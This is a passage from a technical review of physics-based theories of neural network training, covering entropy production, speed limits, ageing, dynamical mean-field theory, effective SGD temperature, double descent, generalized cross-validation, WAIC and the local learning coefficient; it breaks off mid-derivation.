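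Béreux, Decelle and colleagues (2024) had less success with reweighting in *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*. Training simple two-layer energy-based models on strongly clustered data, such as human genomes, became either unstable or too slow. As a new cluster forms in the model, repeatedly copying samples leaves too few independent ones. They preferred to start from a model that already contained the main directions of the data.

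*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same kind of weighting appears in annealed importance sampling, which reaches a difficult distribution through a series of easier ones. *Continuously Tempered Diffusion Samplers* (2025) uses a version of it to correct samples from a trained diffusion model, though a poor estimate of the free energy biases the correction. These methods apply a known identity to new problems and do not depend on any claim about the noise in SGD.

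### Entropy production and the cost of learning

Entropy production measures how irreversible a process is. It is the average logarithm of how much more likely a path is than the same path in reverse, and it equals the system's gain in entropy plus the heat it gives off divided by temperature. Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, proved that it limits learning:

information learned ≤ ΔS + ΔQ (at T = 1)

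The left side is the mutual information between the true labels and the network's predictions. On the right, ΔS is the change in the weights' entropy and ΔQ is the heat the weights release.

The simplest case is a neuron with one input, one label and one weight, where the weight fluctuates thermally in a quadratic well. Learning pushes the weight by an amount ν towards the side that gives the right answer. A sudden push gives off heat ν²/2, and a very slow one gives off none. For ν = 2, the neuron learns about 0.26 units of information out of a possible log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the entropy of the weight rises by about 0.63. The efficiency is the information learned divided by the sum of the heat and the entropy rise. A sudden push gives off 2 units of heat, so its efficiency is about 10%. Spreading the push over ten relaxation times cuts the heat to 0.36 and raises the efficiency to about 26%. The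 efficiency approaches 100% only when the push is both strong and very slow.

With many weights and the Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when input and output agree, the efficiency stayed below 100% even without heat. The paper's entropy formula seems to lack a factor of ½, but correcting it leaves the efficiency far below 100%. *Thermodynamic efficiency of learning a rule in neural networks* (2017) extends the bound to networks that learn a rule.

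The bound was a new theorem about weights in contact with a heat bath, as in a simple model of synapses. It does not predict how much energy a computer uses to run SGD. Huang and Deng mention a related analogy with Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum heat released by erasing information, and regard making the analogy quantitative for practical training as an open problem.

In *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) explain why the usual definition of entropy production fails for SGD. With finite data, a step can reach only finitely many points, and often no mini-batch leads back to the starting point. The reverse path then has probability zero, so the entropy production is infinite. They added artificial Gaussian noise, calculated the entropy production, and rescaled it as the noise went to zero. To leading order, the result was proportional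 to (η/4)|∇L_B|², where ∇L_B is the mini-batch gradient.

Numerical analysts already knew this term as the correction to the loss for finite steps. A single weight w with loss aw²/2 shows its connection with irreversibility. A forward step multiplies w by 1 − ηa, and a step with −η in place of η multiplies it by 1 + ηa. For ηa = 0.1, the two steps together leave w at 0.99 of its original value, and the 1% difference is the effect of the correction.

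The formula therefore restates a known result, but Ziyin and colleagues also used it to make a less familiar prediction. Because the correction penalizes large gradients, a higher learning rate could push a network with many minima towards regions with smaller gradients and so reduce its fluctuations. They trained a two-layer transformer to reverse sequences of 16 tokens, then multiplied or divided the learning rate by five after 1,000 steps. The higher rate led to smaller fluctuations in the updates, whereas in a linear model it led to larger ones. This is one of their reasons for considering it misleading to call η a temperature. Faster progress at the higher rate might also have shrunk the gradients, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the proposed force.

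### Speed limits

Seroussi, Alemi and colleagues (2023), in *Speed Limits for Deep Learning*, applied a bound from thermodynamics to the time that training takes. For noiseless gradient flow from w₀ to w₁, with the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time, it reads

time ≥ |w₁ − w₀|² ÷ (fall in loss)

One can prove this case without thermodynamics. The weights move at speed |∇L|, and the loss falls at the rate |∇L|². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared length of the path is at most the time multiplied by the total fall in loss. The straight-line distance is no longer than the path, so its square obeys the same limit. Training reaches the limit only if the weights move in a straight line at constant speed.

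Seroussi and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network on up to 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the full batch and very small learning rates to stay close to gradient flow. At first the loss fell quickly with little gain in accuracy, and training was far slower than the limit allows. Training then stayed within a roughly constant factor of the limit. They calculated that networks that behave like kernel regression should stay within such a factor when the initial errors are spread fairly evenly over the directions the network learns at different speeds. If the errors are concentrated in the fast directions, the inefficiency grows with dataset size. The path was nearly as short as a straight line, which suggests that uneven speed causes most of the delay.

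This was a new finding about how networks train, but "optimal" has a narrow meaning here. The bound takes the endpoint and the fall in loss as given, so it cannot be used to tell whether a closer solution would generalize equally well. Multiplying the loss by ten also lowers the bound tenfold, and this can be repeated until the steps are so large that gradient flow breaks down.

*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) derives a similar limit, called the "epistemic speed limit", for whole distributions of weights. A distribution reaches this limit if it moves along the shortest route at constant speed, but training on a fixed objective need not follow that route.

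## Ageing and effective temperature measured over training time

Most of the relations so far require a stationary state or a trained network that has settled, and training may never reach either. Physicists face the same difficulty with glasses, which keep relaxing for as long as anyone has measured them. They study such systems by comparing measurements at two times.

### How a glass ages

If a liquid cools quickly enough, its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement before they can find a better one. The resulting glass still relaxes, but the older it is, the more slowly it does so. Physicists call this ageing. To detect it, they wait for a time t_w after the cooling, record the state of the system, and measure how far its N variables have moved after a further time t:

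Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/N) Σᵢ [wᵢ(t_w + t) − wᵢ(t_w)]²

In a stationary state, this mean squared displacement depends only on t. In an ageing system, it also depends on t_w, and the system takes longer to move a given distance when t_w is larger.

*Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the p-spin model, a standard mathematical model of a glass. Its energy is a sum of products of three variables, with random coefficients. After sudden cooling, the displacement at first rises in the same way for every t_w. It then levels off, as if each variable were confined to a small range, and later rises again. The older the system, the longer this plateau lasts. The system slows because fewer and fewer directions lead downhill as it descends, and those that remain are nearly flat, not because it has to climb energy barriers. The energy therefore levels off well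 above its lowest possible value.

### Ageing in neural networks

Baity-Jesi and colleagues measured the same displacement for the weights of four kinds of network, including an 18-layer residual network with about 20 million weights. They trained with SGD at a constant learning rate and in most cases continued long after the network had classified every training image correctly.

The loss stayed roughly constant at first, then fell in proportion to the logarithm of time, and finally approached zero. During the fall, the weights aged, meaning that how far they moved in a given interval depended on its starting time, t_w. Gradient noise also changes during training, which alters how fast the weights move, so Baity-Jesi and colleagues divided each displacement by the noise strength at t_w. The dependence on t_w remained during the fall but nearly disappeared once the loss was close to zero.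 The weights then diffused along the bottom of the landscape, and only the strength of the noise still changed. The residual network did not reach this stage in the time available. The rescaled curves agreed less well in deeper networks, and they attribute this to noise that changes during the measurement.

Unlike the p-spin model, these networks reached the minimum of their loss, and their displacement curves had no plateau. One network had a single hidden layer of 10,000 units, wide enough that its loss should have no barriers, but it still aged. So flat directions can slow training even without barriers.

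When Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut that hidden layer to 10 units, the loss on CIFAR-10 levelled off above zero. The displacement curves coincided at short times and separated later, much as in the p-spin model. They conjecture a phase transition between overparameterized networks, which train easily, and underparameterized ones, which behave like glasses. This evidence came from a single small network, so the conjecture needed further tests.

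In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025) ran such tests with better control over the noise. They trained about 10,000 networks, each with six hidden layers and at most 34,522 weights, mostly to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They first used SGD to bring each network into a basin of the loss, then switched to full gradients with thermal noise at a fixed temperature T. After a waiting period, they measured how long 10% of the weights took to move more than a small set distance.

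As a glass cools, such relaxation times grow and diverge at a temperature above zero. In the networks, the time grew only as 1/T, as it does for freely diffusing particles. In underparameterized networks and in networks with weight decay, it stopped growing below a certain temperature, because the slope of the loss then moved the weights more than the noise did. Kerr Winter and Janssen also found no caging. A small plateau appeared at low temperatures, but it also appeared at T = 0, so it could not have come from noise pushing the network out of a cage.

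They found ageing only below the temperature at which the slope becomes dominant, and never in overparameterized networks. This is consistent with the 2018 results, because their overparameterized networks had already reached nearly zero loss when the measurements began, and ageing had stopped by that stage in the earlier experiments. The waiting times ran from 20,000 to 150,000 steps, too narrow a range to establish how the relaxation time grows with age.

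Ageing is also weaker evidence for a glass than it may seem, because it can occur with a single minimum and no disorder. For example, a single weight with loss w⁴/4, trained by continuous gradient descent without noise, approaches zero as 1/√(2t). Halving the remaining distance takes three times as long as the weight has already been moving, so the relaxation time is proportional to age. The low-temperature networks of Kerr Winter and Janssen may likewise have been moving slowly towards a minimum.

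The same caution applies to their closest numerical match with glass theory. The fraction of weights that had not yet moved fell as t^−0.48, close to the exponent of −0.5 that a simplified theory of glasses predicts, but free diffusion in one dimension also gives −0.5.

Ageing can differ between the layers of a network. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) reports a thermally trained network whose middle layers had reached equilibrium when those near the input and output had not. A single age or temperature for the whole network would hide this difference.

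### Dynamical mean-field theory

These experiments recorded how the weights moved but not how they responded to a push, so they cannot test the dynamic FDT. Testing it requires both the correlation function C and the response function R. For some simple networks, dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) provides both. It replaces the equations for very many weights with an equation for one typical weight.

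Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics*, derive it for a single-layer network with N weights and αN random training examples. The length of the weight vector stays fixed, and gradient descent runs in continuous time. The derivation follows one weight w:

1. Leave w out and let the other weights train without it. Each training example exerts a small force on the place where w would be. With many examples, these forces add up to a Gaussian random force F(t).
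2. Put w back. It changes the network's output on each example by an amount of order 1/√N, so the other weights shift slightly. Because the change is so small, first-order response theory is enough to calculate the shift.
3. The shifted weights act back on w. This adds a force that depends on where w was at earlier times.
4. All the weights are statistically alike, so the strength of F and the size of this memory force must agree with averages over the same random process.

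The result is

dw/dt = F(t) − α ∫₀ᵗ K(t, t′) w(t′) dt′ − μ(t) w(t)

where K describes the memory and μ combines the average curvature of the loss with the constraint on length. A companion equation describes the output on a single example. In practice one guesses the correlations of F and the functions K and μ, simulates the process many times, computes new averages, and repeats until they stop changing.

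A random force acts on the single weight, much as molecules push on a grain in water, even though the original training had no randomness beyond the data and the starting point. In thermal equilibrium, the dynamic FDT would fix the relation between the memory and the random force. DMFT does not assume that relation, so one can use it to check whether C and R satisfy the theorem.

Over a fixed stretch of training, the method becomes exact as the network size N goes to infinity, so it cannot describe events whose waiting time grows with N, such as crossing a barrier that gets higher as N grows. Bonnaire and colleagues also consider solving the equations numerically a bottleneck. For systems that age, theorists usually simplify the equations by assuming two time scales. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) does this for wide quadratic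 networks. It treats the slow variables as frozen while the fast ones settle, and lets the slow ones change over times comparable to the system's age.

### An effective temperature for SGD

Mignacco and Urbani used DMFT to measure an effective temperature for SGD in a simple problem, where a single-layer network is trained to separate two Gaussian clouds of data, one for each label. An example contributes to the loss only if the network misclassifies it or classifies it correctly by less than a set margin. With few enough examples per weight, the network can classify every example correctly by at least that margin, and the training loss reaches zero. With more examples, the overlap between the clouds keeps the loss positive.

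In the second case, SGD settles into a stationary state around a unique minimum. Mignacco and Urbani held a weak push on from time t′ and calculated the accumulated response χ up to time t. They divided both χ and the correlation C by the value of C at t = t′. The dynamic FDT then becomes

χ = (1 − C)/T

For ordinary SGD, the plot of χ against C was very nearly the straight line the theorem predicts. With six examples per weight, a tenth of the examples in each batch and a learning rate of 0.1, the effective temperature was 0.015. It rose with the learning rate and approached zero as the learning rate did.

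A straight line is informative because uneven noise would usually bend it. Suppose one weight has curvature 1, another has curvature 10, and both have variance 1. Their temperatures, variance times curvature, are 1 and 10. The slope of their combined plot corresponds to a temperature of 5.5 at the start and 1 at the end, because the hotter direction relaxes first. The variances of real networks in the previous sections suggest a similar bend. In the Gaussian problem, however, all the weights are statistically alike and the landscape has one minimum, so a common temperature is much more plausible there than in a deep network. Mignacco and Urbani also used only one kind of observable, and others might give different slopes.

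A variant called persistent SGD, which keeps each example in or out of the batch for a while, does produce a bend. Over short times the network fits the current batch, and its effective temperature is low. Over longer times the line straightens and gives a temperature that is higher the longer examples stay out of the batch.

Mignacco and Urbani were surprised to find that the effective temperature was highest at an intermediate batch size. It must vanish when every batch contains all the data, but one would expect small batches to be the noisiest. Their update rule probably explains much of the peak, because it adds up the gradients in the batch without dividing by the batch size. If each example enters the batch with probability b, the noise variance is then proportional to b(1 − b), which is zero at b = 0 and b = 1 and highest at b = 1/2. Most training code divides by the batch size, which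 makes the variance proportional to (1 − b)/b, and this decreases steadily as b grows. The peak therefore gives little reason to expect training in practice to be noisiest at intermediate batch sizes.

When the training loss can reach zero, the temperature also tends to zero, because the gradient noise vanishes once every example satisfies the margin. (Li and Goldenfeld found that overparameterized regression behaves differently and violates the theorem.) To compare noise levels in this case, Mignacco and Urbani started two copies from the same weights, trained them on different random batches, and measured how far apart they ended up. This distance depended on batch size and persistence much as the temperature had. Noisier training also left fewer examples exactly at the margin, which means more room around the solution and perhaps a more robust classifier.

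In an ageing mean-field glass, the plot of χ against C has two straight parts. The slope for fast motion gives the temperature of the surroundings, and the slope for slow motion gives a higher effective temperature. Mignacco and Urbani expect underparameterized deep networks to have rough landscapes in which gradient descent would age like this. But they point out that driving a glass, for example by deforming it steadily, stops its ageing, and that SGD noise might likewise stop a network's ageing.

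### Pushing real training runs

For larger networks, the direct approach is to change a training run slightly and measure the effect. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, altered one copy, and trained both on identical batches. At the end, they measured the distance between the copies and the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between them.

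For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large barrier. After only 0.5% of training, the same changes had much less effect, and halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the initial weight scale produced any barrier. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, contrary to what linearized dynamics would predict. It also followed nearly the same curve whatever the size of the change, whereas a linear response would have doubled when the change doubled.

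This rules out linear response for the position of an individual network early in training, but perhaps not for averages over many runs. Similarly, a tiny push to a gas leaves its molecules in completely different places, but the pressure responds smoothly. Sensitivity does not always fall with more training. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT language models on two language-inference tasks, the checkpoints with the most pretraining had the largest barriers.

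The early loss of sensitivity can look like ageing. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) studies copies of a network during grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalizes. Copies that separated at the start of training became less similar in two stages, with a plateau between them, whereas copies that separated after 100 or 1,000 training steps stayed nearly identical for a long time. The paper interprets this as glassy ageing, but a brief sensitive phase like the one in the residual networks could explain at least why the copies that separated later stayed so similar.

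A theory of responses is useful only if the responses are repeatable. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested repeatability on a one-layer transformer that learns to add numbers modulo 97. Truong took 114 checkpoints from 20 training runs, all from before the network had generalized, and continued each checkpoint three times with weight decay tripled for 200 steps and three times without the change. Truong paired each perturbed continuation with an unperturbed one that used the same batches, and measured the response as the difference in the logarithm of the test loss between the two.

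After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93.4% of the combined variance, and differences between repeated continuations accounted for the rest. The response, measured in test loss, typically varied by a factor of about 2.3 between checkpoints and 1.25 between repeats. The checkpoints' share of the variance fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000, because the variation between repeats grew faster. Truong fixed the design before training these runs, so the 93.4% figure is fairly strong evidence, for this one task, that the response after 500 steps depends mainly on the checkpoint. It does not show that any other property of the checkpoint predicts the response.

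Truong then looked for such a predictor among 15 descriptors of the weights, internal representations and gradients. Within a run, they explained between 10% and 18% of the variance in response left after accounting for weight length and loss. Across runs, Truong used them to find pairs of checkpoints that would respond alike. Adding the descriptors to weight length and loss improved the matches by 16.1%. But when Truong shuffled the part of the descriptors that weight length and loss could not explain, the median improvement was still 12.9%, and 30% of the shuffles did at least as well as the real descriptors.

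The failure is less conclusive than the repeatability. When Truong added an artificial signal to the descriptors, the test detected it reliably only when it was about eight times as strong as the real one, so the test could have missed a weak but useful signal. The experiment also used only one size of push and did not compare responses with fluctuations, so it tested neither linearity nor the FDT.

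Wang (2026), in *Training, learning and inference*, tested linearity on small language models trained with the nanoGPT code. Wang applied 12.5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each update the optimizer had computed to the same network, and measured the change in the right answer's margin over its competitors. Some responses were nearly proportional to the size of the update. Others levelled off, accelerated, reversed direction or changed sign. First- and second-order approximations described some of the small steps but did not reliably predict the result of the full update.

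Yet a second-order formula correctly predicted whether the model would be right after the full update in 4,652 of 5,088 cases from held-out runs, or 91.4%. The two results are compatible, because a prediction can get the size of a change badly wrong and still put the margin on the correct side of zero. The formula caught 99% of the changes from right to wrong and 84% of those from wrong to right, so it does more than assume that nothing changes. Local derivatives may therefore be good enough to predict which answers flip in one step. However, they describe one network over one update, and small errors could add up over the thousands of updates in a training run.

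## Test error near the point where parameters match training examples

In linear regression, how the weights respond to a push also determines how well the trained model predicts new data. Li and Goldenfeld used this connection to explain double descent, a pattern in which error on new examples (test error) peaks and then falls as the model grows.

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and others found that test error often peaks near the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, and falls again in larger models. This extends the textbook view that a model with too few parameters can't represent the data and one with too many fits the noise, so the best size lies in between. The peak and later fall appear when training reuses a fixed dataset many times.

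### Test error as a susceptibility

Li and Goldenfeld studied a model with d weights and N training examples. Each label is a weighted sum of d random inputs plus noise of variance D, and the model must recover the true weights by SGD on the squared error. Each step includes each example with probability γ. They took the step size to zero, made d and N very large at a fixed ratio α = d/N, and solved the equations with DMFT. Below the threshold, at α < 1, the final test error is

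test error = D(1 + γχ) = D/(1 − α)

Here χ is the susceptibility, which is how far a weight eventually shifts per unit of steady push. For D = 1 and α = 0.5, γχ is 1 and the test error is 2, half of which comes from unavoidable noise in the new labels. The training error is D(1 − α) = 0.5.

The first formula also follows from ordinary least squares. Let H be the curvature matrix of the loss summed over the examples. Since each step uses a fraction γ of the examples, a steady push h shifts the weights by H⁻¹h/γ, so γχ is the average diagonal entry of H⁻¹. If we redraw the label noise and train again, the final weights vary from one training set to the next with covariance DH⁻¹. Their average variance is therefore Dγχ, which equals the excess test error. This is a fluctuation–response relation in which D plays the role of temperature and the fluctuations are across training sets rather than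 over time within one run.

The peak in test error comes from directions in weight space that the training data barely constrain. As α approaches 1, the curvature of the loss along some of these directions approaches zero, and the inverses of these small curvatures dominate χ. Label noise then moves the weights far along these directions, which hardly changes the predictions on training examples but does change the predictions on new ones.

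Above the threshold, the data leave a share ρ = (α − 1)/α of the directions completely unconstrained. A brief push along one of them shifts the weights permanently. The response therefore levels off at ρ instead of decaying, and χ is infinite. The test error becomes

test error = ρC₀ + D/ρ

where C₀ is the mean squared difference between the initial and true weights. With zero initial weights and true weights of variance 1 (unit signal), C₀ is 1. At α = 2 and D = 1, the test error is then 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. Starting from random weights of variance 1 doubles C₀ and raises it to 3. Below the threshold, the starting point makes no difference to the final error.

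Li and Goldenfeld checked the formulas with 1,000 examples, D = 1 and γ = 0.5, averaging ten runs at each α. The final training and test errors agreed with the predictions on both sides of the threshold, and DMFT also reproduced the error curves over the first 200 steps. Close to the threshold, the time the errors take to settle grows as 1/(1 − α)². At α = 1 the test error keeps growing as the square root of training time, so stopping early avoids much of the peak.

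### Does the theorem hold below the threshold?

Li and Goldenfeld conclude that the dynamic FDT holds below the threshold, with an effective temperature of C₀/2. This is doubtful because C₀ depends on the initial weights, and a system in equilibrium should no longer depend on them. There is also no gradient noise to keep the weights moving when the step size vanishes.

The value C₀/2 relies on the assumption that the correlation between two times depends only on the difference between them. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) shows that in the same kind of regression without label noise, the correlation depends on the sum of the two times, as expected if its only source is an initial error that dies away. The assumption in effect replaces the single random displacement at the start of training with continual random displacements, which would give the weights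 a temperature of C₀/2.

The failure above the threshold is better established. A weight that keeps every displacement along an unconstrained direction has no equilibrium distribution along that direction, whatever one assumes about correlations. Li and Goldenfeld compare this with a superconductor, in which a current persists without a voltage, and ρ corresponds to the density of superconducting electrons. The comparison by itself gives little insight into learning, because the low-frequency form that the two response functions share also describes how the velocity of a puck on frictionless ice responds to a force.

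### How much the second descent helps

Li and Goldenfeld argue that this memory of the initial weights explains why very large models generalize well, because it confines training to a subspace near the starting point, limiting how much noise the model can fit. The formula only partly supports this argument. As ρ grows, the noise term D/ρ falls, but ρC₀ rises because the model learns nothing in the unconstrained directions. With D = 1 and unit signal, the total never drops below 2, the error from always predicting zero.

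Less noise makes the second descent more useful. With D = 0.04, the lowest test error above the threshold is 0.4, at α = 1.25, compared with 1.04 for always predicting zero. A model at α = 0.5 still does much better, with an error of 0.08.

The model also differs from the usual experiment, in which researchers enlarge a network while keeping the task fixed. Here each added weight comes with another input that affects the labels, so the task gets harder as α rises. One can instead keep d fixed and vary α by changing the number of examples. Adding examples then makes the unregularized model worse as α falls from 2 towards 1.

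A penalty on large weights, λ|w|²/2, prevents this. Li and Goldenfeld show that a weak penalty limits the height of the peak to roughly a constant times 1/√λ and moves the peak slightly to the left. Simulations with 10,000 examples confirmed both effects. Their exact formula also covers strong penalties. The table gives its results for D = 1, unit signal and γ = 1, with zero initial weights in the unpenalized case. At this noise level, λ = 1 is best.

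| Weights per example α | Training error, no penalty | Test error, no penalty | Test error, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 11.1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.01 | 1.95 |

With the best penalty, the test error rises as the number of examples per weight falls, without a peak or a second descent. In this model, double descent therefore results from leaving out the penalty.

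The sampling fraction γ affects the speed of training, and it affects the final error only if the loss includes a penalty. A simple explanation is that, in Li and Goldenfeld's update rule, γ scales the gradient of the data term but not that of the penalty, so sampling half the examples has the same effect on the final weights as doubling λ. Li and Goldenfeld instead attribute the change in error to gradient noise helping the weights reach flatter minima, but the penalized loss is quadratic and has only one minimum.

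### Generalized cross-validation as a response formula

The training error D(1 − α) and the test error D/(1 − α) differ by a factor that does not involve the noise:

test error = (1 + γχ)² × training error

At α = 0.5 this gives 2² × 0.5 = 2. Since 1 + γχ equals 1/(1 − α), one can predict the test error from the training error and the numbers of weights and examples, without knowing D or the true weights. Statisticians have used this rule, called generalized cross-validation (GCV), since the late 1970s.

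Bordelon and Pehlevan's derivation of DMFT shows why a response appears in the rule. It adds one example to a dataset and follows the consequences, which for the final errors are:

1. Train without the example. The model's error on it, e, is then a typical test error.
2. Add the example and continue training. As long as some error Δ remains, the example exerts a steady push on the weights.
3. The weights respond, and this changes the model's prediction for the example by γχΔ in the direction that reduces the error.
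4. The remaining error therefore satisfies Δ = e − γχΔ, so Δ = e/(1 + γχ).

Squaring and averaging over examples gives generalized cross-validation (GCV). Training on an example makes the error on it smaller than it would be on new data, and the susceptibility measures by how much.

With a penalty, the rule divides the training error by the square of

(1/N) Σᵢ λ/(λ + sᵢ)

where the sᵢ are the N eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between training examples, and λ now multiplies |w|² in a loss averaged over the examples. Each term is the fraction of one pattern in the labels that the penalty prevents the model from fitting. Above the threshold, the training error and this sum both go to zero as λ does, but their ratio has a finite limit, so the rule still works for models that fit every example.

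Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (*More Than a Toy*, 2022) tested generalized cross-validation (GCV) on real images. They took residual networks with 18 to 101 layers and described each image by the gradient of the network's output with respect to all the network's weights. They fitted a linear model to these features, which is a form of kernel regression. Over a wide range of dataset sizes and penalties, more than 90% of the predicted test errors were within 0.09 of the measured ones, in both absolute and relative terms. The predictions were nearly perfect for strong penalties and slightly off for weak ones.

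Another test compared GCV with two other predictors on five combinations of network and dataset. The correlation between predicted and measured error was 0.979 to 0.999 for GCV and 0.08 to 0.98 for a predictor based only on the eigenvalues, even though two of that predictor's constants were fitted to the measured errors. A predictor based on the length of the weight vector had a negative correlation in every case. These results are strong evidence for GCV, because GCV used only the training data and the real images did not follow the random-input model.

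The rule assumes that training examples are independent. Suppose we duplicate every example in the model with α = 0.5. The fitted weights stay the same, so the training error is still 0.5 and the test error still 2. But the apparent α is 0.25, so GCV estimates the test error as 0.5/0.75², or about 0.89. This could be a serious problem for text collected from the web, where near-duplicates are common. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) addresses the more general case of correlated examples.

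### Random matrices and deeper networks

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) had already derived equivalent error formulas for zero initial weights from the theory of large random matrices, and it credits earlier work with the same results. Its simulations over 20 random training sets matched the theory, including GCV's prediction of the test error.

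The two approaches agree because the response function in linear regression is an average of decaying exponentials, one for each eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. As Bordelon and Pehlevan explain, the response function therefore contains the same information as the eigenvalues, and it levels off at the fraction of eigenvalues that are zero. Li and Goldenfeld also account for arbitrary initial weights and give a formula for how the error evolves near the threshold.

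Response functions are more useful when the eigenvalues governing training do not determine the test error. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that this is the case for a random-feature model, which passes the inputs through a fixed random matrix and trains weights on the result. Calculating its test error also requires the correlation function. Near the threshold where the number of parameters equals the number of training examples, the test error can rise and fall during training.

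*Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) applies the same approach to networks with many layers whose internal features change during training. It splits the test error into a bias, a part due to limited width and a part due to limited data, and calculates all three from correlation and response functions for the separate layers. A single susceptibility no longer gives the test error. The networks are still linear functions of their inputs, and the theory assumes a fixed number of training steps as the networks grow.

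Li and Goldenfeld expect the behavior near the threshold to be similar across architectures, but leave nonlinear networks to future work. Counting parameters is unlikely to be enough to predict test error in real networks. Wei and colleagues found that the gradient features of pretrained networks had a higher effective dimension than those of untrained ones, yet generalized better, because the labels lined up better with the directions the features emphasized.

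Kernel regression also keeps the features fixed, while ordinary training changes them. On CIFAR-100, Wei and colleagues measured a classification error of 19.0% for kernel regression with features from a pretrained 34-layer network, compared with 15.9% after fine-tuning the whole network. GCV predicts the squared error of the kernel model, but the test does not show that it would predict the improvement from fine-tuning. The theory applies even less directly to language-model pretraining, where the model sees most of its text only once and so has no fixed set of examples to fit exactly.

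## Posterior fluctuations as measures of generalization and complexity

Generalized cross-validation predicts test error from the training error and a susceptibility. For a Bayesian posterior, the fluctuation–response identity replaces that susceptibility with a variance, which gives a similar rule for nonlinear models such as neural networks. The posterior's average loss also gives the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how complex a trained network is.

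### The functional variance

A Bayesian model predicts by averaging over its posterior. Let pᵢ be the probability that a network with weights w gives to training example i. The model's loss on that example is −log⟨pᵢ⟩, where the brackets denote the posterior average. To remove the example from the training set, we divide the posterior density at each w by pᵢ and normalize. The average of pᵢ then becomes 1/⟨1/pᵢ⟩, and the loss becomes log⟨1/pᵢ⟩. With ℓᵢ = −log pᵢ, expanding both losses to second order gives

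loss with the example: −log⟨exp(−ℓᵢ)⟩ ≈ ⟨ℓᵢ⟩ − Var(ℓᵢ)/2

loss without the example: log⟨exp(ℓᵢ)⟩ ≈ ⟨ℓᵢ⟩ + Var(ℓᵢ)/2

Training on example i lowers its loss ℓᵢ by the posterior variance of ℓᵢ. The sum of these variances over all n examples is the functional variance V. Adding V/n to the training loss gives the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC). Covariances between the losses of different examples help with data attribution.

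Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, proved that WAIC matches leave-one-out cross-validation to within a term of order 1/n². Averaged over training sets, it also matches the test loss, up to terms smaller than 1/n. The proof covers singular models, in which different weights can give the same predictions or the loss has no curvature in some directions. Neural networks are singular, and many older criteria fail for them.

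For example, suppose we estimate the mean of 100 points from a Gaussian with variance 1, starting from a flat prior. The posterior for the mean has variance 1/100. If a point lies at distance r from the sample mean, the posterior variance of its loss is about r²/100. Since r² averages about 1, summing over the 100 points gives V of about 1, and the predicted gap between test and training loss is V/n = 0.01. Calculating both losses directly gives a gap of 1/101, or about 0.0099.

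Here V is about 1, the number of parameters, which the Akaike information criterion (AIC) also uses. The two criteria differ when the model is wrong. If the points have variance 4 but the model assumes 1, V rises to about 4 and the true gap to about 0.04, while AIC's estimate stays at 0.01. *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) derives the gap for models of this kind, which cannot represent the true distribution but have a single, curved minimum.

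Watanabe tested WAIC on a singular model, a network with three hidden units and 18 weights trained to imitate a network with one hidden unit. Over 100 training sets of 200 examples each, the network's test loss averaged 0.0264 above the best possible value. WAIC's estimate of this excess averaged 0.0278, whereas counting parameters would give 18/(2 × 200) = 0.045.

WAIC and the test loss agree only on average. Across the 100 training sets, their correlation was −0.87, so the posteriors that predicted best tended to have the worst WAIC scores. Watanabe proved that for large n the test error and the cross-validation error add up to a constant, so this pattern is general. WAIC can therefore help to choose between models, but it can't be used to judge whether a particular training set led to better predictions than usual.

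WAIC also requires accurate posterior samples, and the proof relies on a condition that can fail when a model is both singular and unable to represent the true distribution, as language models probably are. The version above applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, but *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) gives a version for a single network drawn at random from the posterior, with the same correction to leading order.

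### Defining and estimating the LLC

When a model can represent the true distribution, the average test error of its Bayesian predictions exceeds the best possible value by λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of training examples. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. In a singular model it can be much smaller, which is why Watanabe's network generalized better than expected from its parameter count.

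*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) defines the LLC, a version of λ for a single trained network. Near a minimum w₀ of the loss L, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of L(w₀) is proportional to ε^λ as ε shrinks, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. If L = w², the interval where w² < ε has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If L = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. A completely flat direction adds nothing to λ. Halving ε means specifying the weights with λ more bits, so a network with a low LLC is simpler in the sense that it needs less precise weights.

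The LLC also determines the average loss of the localized posterior. If the volume law holds wherever the posterior is concentrated, its normalizing constant is

Z = ∫ exp(−nβε) ε^(λ−1) dε ∝ (nβ)^(−λ)

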